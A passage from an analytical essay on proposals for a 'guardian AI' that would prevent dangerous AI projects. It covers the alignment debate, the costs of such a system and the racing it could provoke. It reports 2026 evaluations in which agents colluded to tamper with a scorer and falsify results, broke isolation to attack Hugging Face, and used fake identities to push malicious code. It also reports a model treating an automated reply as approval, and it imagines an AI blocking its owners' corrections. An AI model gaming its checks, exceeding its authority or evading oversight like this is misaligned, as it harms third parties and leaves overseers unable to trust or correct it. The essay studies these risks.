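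Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks imperfect methods may raise S far enough. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a discussion from late 2021, he agrees that the main danger comes from AIs that forecast the results of their actions and look for ways around obstacles, and that plans with very large effects need this kind of reasoning. But if an AI only describes its plans and leaves people to carry them out, a plan that causes extinction would have to be so complicated that those people did not realize where it was leading. Shah thinks there is a real chance that restrictions like this will work up to the capability needed for a pivotal act. He also thinks AIs might end up with good enough goals without much special effort.

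Yudkowsky says that asking for an AI weak enough to be safe but strong enough to save the world is like asking for "nonwet water". A plan that could save the world if humans carried it out is dangerous even if the AI never acts on it. He thinks optimists avoid this problem by keeping their proposals abstract, which in effect lets them combine the power of one system with the safety of another. When asked how powerful their AI is, they imagine it providing complete recipes for microscopic factories, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint.

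Which requirement is harder depends largely on whether a fairly weak AI can do useful alignment research. If it can, its owners could use it to raise S before they needed a stronger AI. Yudkowsky considers alignment research an extreme example of work that requires a lethally powerful AI. Richard Ngo replies that people have general intelligence and cannot destroy the world, so general intelligence is not always that dangerous. He cares more about how much people can achieve with AIs below the dangerous level.

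To use such research, people also have to be able to check it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that checking an answer is much easier than finding one in almost every field. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI that writes megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place, which no human could check. They may both be right about different outputs. An expert could check a proof, or a proposed test for hidden goals, in far less time than it took to invent. So a weak AI has the best chance of helping if its owners ask it for things they can check.

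### What restraint costs a guardian

Where Yudkowsky worries mostly about whether people can control a guardian AI, dynomight asks whether a controlled one would win. Many of the usual ways to make an AI safe would also make it lose to a rival without the same restrictions:

- A guardian with limited capabilities would be no match for a cleverer AI without those limits.
- A guardian that only follows orders would lose to one that pursues its goals independently.
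- An oracle, which answers questions but never acts, could not even win a game of StarCraft, a fast-moving video game.
- A guardian in a box, with little access to the outside world, could not stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes.

The owners could remove these restrictions and rely on something else, such as supervision by a less powerful AI. They might put the guardian in charge of every weapons system and let it release a protective virus as soon as it detected an engineered plague. But if supervision made the guardian slower or less well informed, it could still lose to an unsupervised AI. In dynomight's view, the owners can then only tell the guardian to prevent any new AI by whatever means necessary, hope that its head start lasts for ever, or hope that safety measures don't make it any less capable.

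This argument mostly concerns a contest between two AIs that are equal apart from the restrictions. A real guardian might have more chips, better information and help from the police. If the restrictions reduced its performance by 20%, its unrestricted performance would need to be 25% higher than its rival's to match it. That could be quite achievable for a government.

How long a guardian's head start lasts depends on whether alignment restrictions reduce its research capacity once or slow the growth of that capacity. Suppose the guardian and a rival would both double their capacity every year, and the guardian starts with four times as much. If the restrictions cut the guardian's capacity by 20% once, its lead falls to 3.2 times and stays there. If they instead make its doublings 10% less frequent, the rival catches up after 20 years, or after four years if the doublings are half as frequent.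 So a guardian whose growth is even slightly slower than its rival's could keep its lead temporarily but not permanently.

Stopping a half-finished training run also takes less ability than defeating a finished AI. This makes early prevention the most realistic of dynomight's three possibilities, but also the one that depends most on surveillance. A reader of the post thinks, without giving evidence, that every major AI laboratory already has this plan but doesn't admit it.

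Developers might be able to make the alignment tax, meaning what they lose by aligning an AI, very small. A wiki entry by markovial and Dakara describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has any reason to use an unaligned AI. If it is total, making an AI safe makes it useless, so developers have to choose between an unsafe AI and none. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, which Christiano (2020) discusses in the talk *Current work in AI alignment*. Researchers can do this by improving the kinds of AI that are easier to align, or by making existing kinds easier to align.

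*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety work can even make AI more capable. A commonly cited example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. Raters usually reward helpfulness as well as good behaviour, so the model improves at both. A commenter on the piece accepts that the benefits of this kind of training may outweigh the resources it takes, but thinks the model will still be at a disadvantage whenever it is running, because it will refuse some tasks that an unaligned model would do.

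For a guardian AI, the most important drawback of safety measures is how much they hinder it while it operates. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request annoys somebody, but a guardian that waits ten minutes for a person to approve an action might lose to an AI that doesn't wait. If safety measures barely hinder ordinary products, that is therefore only weak evidence that they would barely hinder a guardian.

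### Competitive AI instead of one decisive act

Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks that AI could disempower humanity in an abrupt "coup", and that it is more likely to take years than decades to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AIs can reduce the danger a little at a time. They could advance alignment research and give convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth, perhaps by taking profitable opportunities before it could or securing the computers it would otherwise break into.

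Christiano also objects to how much power many pivotal acts would require. A laboratory that could restrict powerful computers everywhere could also dictate anything else. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how effectively they would respond. Getting governments to adopt the same restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity overall.

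According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he cares more than the institute does about making aligned AIs competitive with unaligned ones. This changes the requirement in the model. Yudkowsky's plan needs S to reach R once, for a single very large task. Christiano's plan doesn't need one large jump in S, but it needs S to keep up with F, without long pauses, for as long as somebody might build an unaligned AI. The alignment cost also has to stay low throughout that period.

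How much performance developers can give up to align their AI depends on how many developers are careful and on the offence-defence balance. Suppose careful developers control four times as much AI as careless ones, and only the total amount matters. If defence takes the same resources as attack, the careful side can lose up to 75% of its performance and still defend itself. If defence takes three times the resources, the careful side can lose only 25%. If defence takes more than four times the resources, the careful side can't defend itself even if alignment doesn't reduce performance at all, and somebody has to prevent the attack instead.

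Christiano's optimism depends on gradual progress. He expects an AI that can build advanced nanotechnology to arrive only after earlier AIs have transformed research or caused disaster in more ordinary ways. He thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities until then, because developers keep training their models to do impressive things, which would select against a model that held back. He also thinks that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it will be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

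However, speeding up all research does not necessarily help. In the earlier example, R rose by 4 points a year and S by 2, so the treaty plan remained feasible for 5 years. If AI doubles both rates, that falls to 2.5 years. Researchers get as much done in that time as they would have in 5 years, but governments may not. AI assistance keeps the plan feasible for longer only if it narrows the gap between the two rates, which means speeding up safety research much more than dangerous development. Christiano himself says that automated research does not make the problem go away.

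### If alignment is solved

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that technical alignment succeeds. He expects the first advanced AIs to follow their owners' orders rather than pursue the good of humanity, because obedience looks easier to achieve and people who run AI projects like power. In the model, S is then at least as high as F and alignment is no longer an obstacle, but Herd still thinks disaster is likely.

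Herd expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which the first advanced AIs could not make tiny machines to melt everybody's chips. Their owners would have to sabotage rival software and then watch everyone to prevent new projects. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try it. If nobody acts, self-improving AIs will spread. Herd compares their owners' situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. The players get only one round, so they cannot build trust, and their number keeps growing.

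One commenter replies that a winning first strike would also make a pivotal act feasible. The commenter adds that if pivotal acts are too hard, even a successful attacker cannot stop somebody else from building a newer AI that displaces it. On this view, Herd cannot consistently treat attack as easy and prevention as hard.

Herd answers that the most ruthless would probably strike first, which makes sense if R differs from group to group. Suppose a group willing to kill any number of people needs a capability of 50 to defeat its rivals, while a group that wants to avoid deaths needs 65. At a capability between 50 and 65, only the ruthless group can win. So the commenter is right that somebody can perform a decisive act, but Herd has good reason to fear who it will be. Herd adds that a successful act can still be bloody, and that a group that delays may eventually face an even bloodier one.

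The discussion did change his prediction. He now expects the first groups with such AIs to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if this is risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits with other countries. Another commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that the owners of an obedient AI could tell it to serve the combined goals of all humanity and invite others to join them. This would work best if outsiders found it hard to keep up with a large, well-funded alliance.

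### Political obstacles

Both of these hopes depend on other people's cooperation, and some writers think this is the main difficulty. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that weak pivotal acts do not exist, and takes it as a reason why no single institution should attempt a strong one. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and what Critch calls a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed or installed a part of it. He argues that the process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece and cause less alarm, but he does not claim that humanity will manage it.

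Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said that he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, which a vaguer plan would obscure. Another commenter pointed out that a device emitting a destructive pulse may be little different from a missile, and that a false alarm could send one into a country that never agreed to the system. Sharing the work among many institutions would make each step more legitimate, but some of them would still have to use force against anyone who refused.

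Yudkowsky also sees a political obstacle. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, an account of the debate with Ngo, quotes him as saying that no powerful enough act lies within the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable. He treats this as a separate problem and thinks even a politically acceptable plan would need an AI that nobody yet knows how to align.

The capability and alignment requirements partly overlap, because a guardian AI is aligned only if it stays within what its legitimate controllers authorise. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the case of an AI with something like a human conscience. Such an AI faces no conflict if people support blocking unsafe AI projects, but if they oppose it, the AI must either let the projects continue or fight the people it is supposed to protect, who would then stop regarding it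 as good. Better technical alignment does not remove the need to choose between these two outcomes.

In the worked example, treaties lower R by 30 points, more than the 20 points that a company acting alone would need from safety research. The values are invented, but permission to enter a building could plausibly replace much of the skill needed to break in. With enough agreement, though, a guardian AI would have little left to do, since inspectors need only meters to check that chips stay off. It would be most useful when governments have agreed to inspections but still expect some cheating.

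A reader of dynomight's post thinks that preventing harmful AI is basically impossible in the long run, and that restrictions mostly hold back ethical developers while others evade them. The reader would put the effort into tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials instead. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that only honest people follow, but it would be weaker if a guardian AI could find the evaders.

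### Takeoff speed and the evidence so far

Many of these disagreements come from different expectations about how quickly AI will go from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. A fast takeoff could give one project enough power to stop everyone else, but little time to correct mistakes. Slower progress makes a guardian easier to align because people have more time to improve their safety methods, but it also makes it harder for one to act alone, since several rivals are likely to reach each level of capability at about the same time.

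| Position | Main obstacle | Assumption about takeoff | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Alignment | Fast, with sharp changes | Safety methods suddenly fail in more capable models |
| Shah | Alignment, though imperfect methods may be enough | Smooth | The same methods keep working as models improve |
| dynomight | Alignment cost | No particular speed, but a lead may not last | Restricted AIs regularly lose to unrestricted ones of similar ability |
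| Christiano | Keeping aligned AI competitive | Gradual, though possibly over only a few years | AI greatly speeds up alignment research before it could take over |
| Herd | The spread of obedient AIs | Fairly slow | AIs reliably follow orders, and many groups obtain them |
| Critch | Coordination | Slow enough for institutions to act | Rival states install and run shared controls |

Rivals have been catching up quickly. If the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, Yudkowsky's estimate of two years for five others to catch up may be too long, although he counts from when somebody can first destroy the world. Short gaps also fit Herd's expectation that dangerous AIs will spread to many owners, and they make it risky for a guardian to rely on a permanent lead.

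AI has become useful for defence before becoming able to overpower everyone, as Christiano expected. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious software flaws using a model that its owner could still restrict. But a reported software flaw is easier to check than a finding in alignment research, because a tester can run the attack and see whether it works. There is no similar test for claims about how a much more capable AI would behave.

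OpenAI's models have broken into other people's systems, which suggests that F is already above S for unsupervised hacking. Yudkowsky could cite this in support of his view that alignment is the bottleneck. Christiano could point out that developers survived the failures and can learn from them, which is how he expects safety methods to improve.

Developers could learn more by applying one safety method, unchanged, to each new generation of models. If it kept working without repairs, Shah's smooth picture would be more credible. If it needed new repairs every time, S would be rising only because people kept working on it, and they would have to find the last repair before the first model that could take over was built. A long run of successes would not reassure Yudkowsky, because he expects the most important problems to appear only when an AI is capable enough to take over.

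## How the preventing system could itself cause a catastrophe

A guardian AI needs abilities that would be dangerous in a rogue system. It could use them against people if it pursued the wrong goal or exceeded its authority. Its controllers could use them to seize power, and anyone who stole a copy of the system could use them for their own purposes.

### Dangerous abilities in a protective system

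Searching purchases, electricity records and private messages for hidden AI projects could also reveal a newspaper's sources or the organisers of a strike. In Turchin's plan, the AI Police would develop from a weapon. He suggests that a state could use narrow AI to learn an enemy's secrets, blackmail its leaders and plant hidden switches in its infrastructure. If the state took over the world with these tools, it would still have them afterwards.

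To stop a project against its owners' will, the AI would have to break into their computers. Some general-purpose models can already do this in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the network of a company doing sensitive research and did not deliberately leave a way in. This is close to what a guardian AI would face. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. A real company would probably be harder to break into, because nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, AISI had switched off one of the usual Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

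A guardian AI might also persuade an engineer to report a secret project, or the project's supplier to stop selling to it. An AI that persuasive could help its owners win an election. An AI that can shut down a data centre can probably shut down a hospital too.

A guardian AI is built to do such work, so it can't refuse it as a public model can. Its safety depends on choosing the right targets and staying within its authority.

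None of this rules out a guardian AI, because doing without one is dangerous too. Let $r$ be the yearly risk of a catastrophe from other people's AI, $e$ the share of that risk that a guardian removes, and $q$ its own yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. If the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad and independent, the guardian lowers the total risk only when

$$q < \frac{e\,r}{1-(1-e)\,r}.$$

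In the earlier example of 20 projects that each have a 1% yearly risk, $r$ is about 18%. A guardian that halved this would be worth having if its own risk was below about 10% a year. If it removed only a tenth of $r$, its own risk would have to be below about 2%. People who agree about how dangerous a guardian is may therefore still disagree about whether it is worth having, because they disagree about how dangerous the world is without one.

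### A goal that is slightly wrong

People would want a guardian AI to prevent catastrophes, but nobody can train an AI on catastrophes that never happened. The owners would have to use something they can measure, such as the number of unauthorised projects still running. That could lead to disaster in a few steps:

1. The AI learns to lower the number, whether or not this lowers the danger.
2. It finds an easier way than catching projects, such as hiding them from the count or shutting down every large computer it can reach.
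3. Its owners notice and try to correct it.
4. The correction would let the number rise again, so the AI uses its access to their computers to prevent it.

A preventing system could cause a catastrophe directly by shutting down every large computer, which would make hospitals, banks and power grids fail. It could also allow one by hiding AI projects, because people would believe they were protected while somebody built a dangerous system.

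Something like the first two steps happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own over many steps) had to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data meant to prove success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents soon worked out how to produce the flag without doing the task. The agents thought the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work to see how they had got the flag, so they began a large joint effort to deceive or tamper with the scorer. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

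The agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had apparently never set up. But the owners of a guardian AI would depend on its records to learn what it had done, and training an AI to produce good records gives it a reason to falsify them.

Training meant to make an AI safer can also have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects the cause was training to resist "prompt injections", instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. A guardian AI would need a lot of this training, since its targets would try to mislead it.

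A guardian AI could also block safe and useful systems indefinitely if its instructions explain what to prevent but not when to stop. Carlsmith, in an essay on restraining AI development, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year, and supposes that safe superintelligence could remove it. Over 200 years, the longest term in Goertzel's proposal, the total risk would be about 18%. Carlsmith thinks at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile, but he warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development can continue. A guardian AI that couldn't recognise a safe project would in effect impose an even stricter standard.

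### The right goal without the authority

An AI can pursue what its owners want and still do things they never allowed. Suppose a government authorises a guardian AI to disable one secret data centre abroad. The AI can't get in directly, so without approval it breaks into a company that supplies software to the data centre and to several banks and power companies. The attack damages all of them. The other country traces the attack and retaliates, and a war begins.

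The July evaluation is the largest known case of AI agents acting outside their authority. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from each other. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 that found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one called the plan malicious and refused to take part.

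These numbers come from an investigation with limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hindustan Times reports that the company detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July.

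The agents' behaviour is discouraging for anyone who hopes that many AIs will police one another. When the agents made contact, their separate attempts to cheat became an organised project, and some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. All of these agents came from one company, though, and a more varied network might have included more that refused.

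AISI had a smaller incident of its own two weeks later. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

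The agents' instructions were partly to blame. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't cover what the agents could do with the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

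AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulation that could not harm real people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model created fake identities, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered harmful code to simulated open-source projects outside the scope of the test. A supply-chain attack like this reaches its targets through software they rely on.

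| Test | Model | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Live internet, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Any unsanctioned action | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Live internet, July 2026 | Five other models | Any unsanctioned action | 0 of 44 |
| Simulation, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% |
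| Simulation, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| Simulation, September 2026 | GPT-5.5 | A completed supply-chain attack | 0% |

The July percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The September figures are also uncertain, because a model that noticed it was in a simulation may have behaved differently than it would in the real world, and AISI can't tell in which direction.

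Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission protects people only if somebody reads the request, and a tired official who has to approve a thousand operations a day may not be a much better safeguard than the automatic reply.

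OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in web browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, which undercut this claim. The claim and the findings could both be correct, because a model can become more careful with somebody's files and less careful when trying to break into a network. The second kind of work matters more for a guardian AI, so good behaviour in an office is weak evidence that a model would be a safe guardian.

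OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on AISI's simulation, also links the decision to this kind of behaviour and to doubts about whether today's safeguards will be enough for future models.

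Later results are more encouraging. In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives its Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) and leaves something useful just outside. An agent that escapes ends up in a second sandbox. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside or tried to escape 21% to 32% of the time, but rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. On what seems to be a narrower measure, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved 25.8% of the time and the newest models 0.6% to 1.6%. One of Siren's developers thinks extra training against breaking rules may explain much of the improvement.

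XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they realise they are being tested. If they behave better because they realise they are being tested, a guardian AI might pass every test and then misbehave on its first real operation.

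These were all tests or training exercises, and none of the systems was a guardian AI. Many of the agents had impossible tasks or vague instructions. AISI ran its tests with the classifiers off, and it stresses that the public can't use the models that way. But a guardian AI would have to run without those classifiers because they block its work, so in this respect the tests are closer to a guardian AI than to a public product.

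Rules for a guardian would also be harder to write than rules for Siren. Anthropic could tell its models exactly where the sandbox ended. A guardian AI has to find targets that nobody has listed, so part of its job is to decide where the boundary is. Even if it went out of bounds in only 2% of its operations, it would do so about 20 times while investigating the 1,000 alarms in the earlier example. It would have an even chance of doing so at least once in the first 35.

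### Controllers who want power

The AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its controllers ask, and making it more obedient would not prevent this. They might acquire it for a good reason and use it properly at first, then widen the definition of a dangerous project to include a foreign competitor, an opposition party's data centre or an encrypted messaging service. Anyone who wanted to resist would need an AI of similar strength, which the system exists to prevent people from building. Its controllers could then stay in power for as long as it worked.

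In the past, anyone who seized power needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to obey, clerks had to keep the files and informers had to report on their neighbours. Any of them could refuse, desert or talk to a journalist. Turchin notes that totalitarian states watched their citizens long before computers, citing the East German Stasi. With a capable and obedient AI, a much smaller group could seize power. This could be a president who has lost an election, a general, or a few executives at the company that trained the model. A single engineer might be enough, if he had secretly built in the kind of override that worried Goertzel.

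Turchin also worries about ordinary corruption. The people inside a superpower can have selfish goals and take reckless risks, keeping the profits and leaving the losses to everybody else, even though the superpower may look rational and cautious from outside. In an extreme case, which he calls a mafia-state, the government cares mostly about its own survival and quick profits, and its strategic decisions get worse. Private individuals might also use the government's AI for their own purposes.

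A corrupt government could be both oppressive and bad at preventing AI disasters. Turchin expects that most attempts to take over the world with narrow AI would have nationalist or sectarian aims, and that the winners would continue to underestimate the danger from superintelligence. They would probably still restrict other people's AI projects, because their own victory would have shown them how powerful AI is. Those restrictions would give the world some protection from rival projects, but the government's own AI could still cause a disaster.

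Governments have so far mostly kept control of weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. A guardian AI would be more tempting to misuse because, unlike a nuclear missile, it would be useful every day for things like reading a rival's email or finding out which official is talking to the press. Each small abuse would also be easy to hide among thousands of legitimate searches.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, generally supports restraining AI development, but his main worry is that doing so could concentrate power. He worries much less about regulation within one country, because a government can forbid a training run without owning a powerful AI, just as the American aviation regulator can ground aircraft without building them. Rival states have no neutral party to do this, so whoever decides which AI projects may continue is likely to also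 own the strongest AI, particularly if a single country enforces the rules through military superiority or everyone joins one enormous project.

How much surveillance a guardian AI needs also depends on what it tries to control. Carlsmith already finds the measures for controlling chips somewhat scary. To be highly confident that nobody is secretly developing better algorithms, a government would have to watch people's work and conversations, and he finds the system this would require much scarier. This gives governments a reason to settle for less than complete prevention. A guardian AI that watched only large data centres would miss some projects, but it would be much less useful to a dictator.

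Carlsmith adds that unrestrained development can also concentrate power. If one company or country raced ahead unopposed, it might become just as dominant, without any checks designed to limit it. Restraint could give societies time to prepare for this. He declines to say which effect is larger overall, and the answer probably depends on the plan.

### Whether a few people may decide

Many people think that no small group should have this much control over everybody's future, however good its intentions. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often hears this objection when he says that somebody will probably have to perform a pivotal act. He agrees with much of it, and would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of powerful AI. Since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever can do it, and that refusing would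 mean letting everyone die. He also doubts that a committee would do well, judging by how committees work today.

Soares's main reply is that stopping a catastrophe and deciding what happens afterwards are separate jobs. The group would end the immediate danger, then hand the larger questions to some process that lets people keep learning and changing their minds. He thinks it would be wrong for the group to make its own values permanent, or even those of a whole modern society, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morality permanently 2,000 years ago.

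He is fairly optimistic that the people involved would do this. The serious alignment researchers he knows all want to avoid deciding the future themselves. He also argues that anyone able to align an AI well enough to end the danger must be unusually competent and sane, and so more likely to see why they should give up the power. And once nobody can destroy the world with AI, people can take as long as they need to choose a good process.

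This is a good answer to the charge that such a group must want to rule the world, but it is less convincing about what the group would do once it had the power. Soares was describing researchers, but a government or a company's board may be giving the orders by then, and people who are skilled at aligning an AI won't necessarily show restraint in politics. Herd's expectation that the most ruthless group would probably strike first is a reason to doubt that it would show restraint. The handover also has no deadline. The group would decide when the danger had passed, and it could always find some remaining threat to justify keeping power for another year.

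Protecting the future is also harder to separate from shaping it than Soares suggests. A reader who strongly agreed with him raised the problem of extreme suffering. If the group leaves people free to choose their own future, some may choose to torture others, but if it forbids torture for ever, it makes one of its own values permanent. Most people would probably accept that rule, but the group would also have to decide what else to allow or forbid, and it would have no obvious right to do so.

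Soares relies mainly on the people in charge having good character, whereas Carlsmith looks for safeguards that would work even if they didn't. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between several independent bodies, requiring openness about what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. A group that sincerely planned to hand over its power could agree to such limits before it had any, when the promise would be easiest to enforce. If it refused, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its sincerity. Soares could fairly answer that an emergency may leave no time to set up these limits, which is a reason to set them up beforehand.

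### A stolen guardian

A guardian AI would be a very attractive target for theft. A thief who copied its model weights would get a system that could find hidden targets and break into them. Using it this way would take less work than using a stolen public model, because the guardian would not have been trained to refuse such tasks. The owners could not get the copy back, and if the thief sold it or put it online, other people would gain one of the most dangerous capabilities the project was meant to contain.

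A theft would also make the original system less useful. People with a secret project could run the stolen copy against their own data centre and adjust their disguise until the copy detected nothing, as Rahman and Tajdari's evader did with its copy of their detector. The system's owners might not find out about the theft for months.

A thief also would not need much money. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's simulated network cost $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts at that price. Many would fail against networks defended by people, but the thief would need only a few successes.

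Security at the leading laboratories may not be good enough to protect such a system. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face also came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He does not say that they reached any model weights. But a company that can lose control of its computers to its own test agents would have trouble keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

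The risk also depends on how many sites the owners run the guardian at. An AI that has to respond within seconds all over the world may need to run at many. If it ran at 50 sites, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40%. A single well-guarded site would be much safer from theft, but it would be slower to respond and easier for an enemy to cut off or destroy.

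A narrow design such as Turchin's would be less dangerous if stolen, because most of its power comes from the state's databases and police rather than from the software. A thief who copied only the software would have no data to search, whereas a thief who copied the weights of a guardian whose power lies mostly in them would gain nearly all of that power. The owners of the narrow system would still have to protect the databases, which would hold private information about nearly everyone, but stolen records go out of date and can't break into anything by themselves.

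## How rivals respond, and proposals for shared control

Others will react to a guardian AI long before it works. A company or government that learns someone is building a system that could shut it down can rush its own AI work, hide it, attack first or try to negotiate. The first three responses make the world more dangerous, even if the guardian would have been perfectly safe.

### The harm done by the intention alone

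Critch, who proposed the "AI immune system", first described this problem in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He objects to plans in which a developer with a safe and powerful AI uses it to force every other AI project to shut down. The developer might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or flood the media with campaigns to get them banned. The developer might also only demonstrate one of these powers and threaten to use it.

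Such a plan needs staff who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other organisations will not want to work with them. As the team grows, its members will know each other less well, and a new recruit with ordinary opinions may look like a traitor. Critch adds in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a developer who would break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI and use it against his employer. If the team ever gets its powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves, and people under that pressure are poorly placed to check whether the AI is safe.

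If a developer plans to use AI to stop others from building dangerous AI, outsiders will probably find out, because people change jobs and talk. Rival developers would then have reason to fear for their data, hardware and physical safety, since an attack on a data centre could accidentally hurt the people inside. Critch expects them to become more desperate and take more risks to finish their own systems first.

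Critch's alternative is for developers to show alarming AI abilities to neutral, influential people before anyone has an AI strong enough for a pivotal act. Those people could then help regulate the technology. Several readers doubted this. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour acting alone do so because they don't believe anyone can persuade the United Nations to care. Another thought that many such people consider a pivotal act a long shot, but regulation an even longer one. Neither reader denies the costs Critch describes, but they disagree with him about whether anything better is available.

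A plan to stop others from building AI could intensify the race, because losing the right to build AI at all is a greater threat than losing a market to a competitor. It is unclear how much difference this would make, since companies already race for profit and governments for power.

### Why a bigger prize means less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

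A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team wins and that team's AI works, where $e$ is called "enmity". If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A winner that only sells a better product leaves its rivals somewhat poorer, but a winner that controls all later AI development could leave them with nothing they value, so a guardian AI controlled by one team raises $e$.

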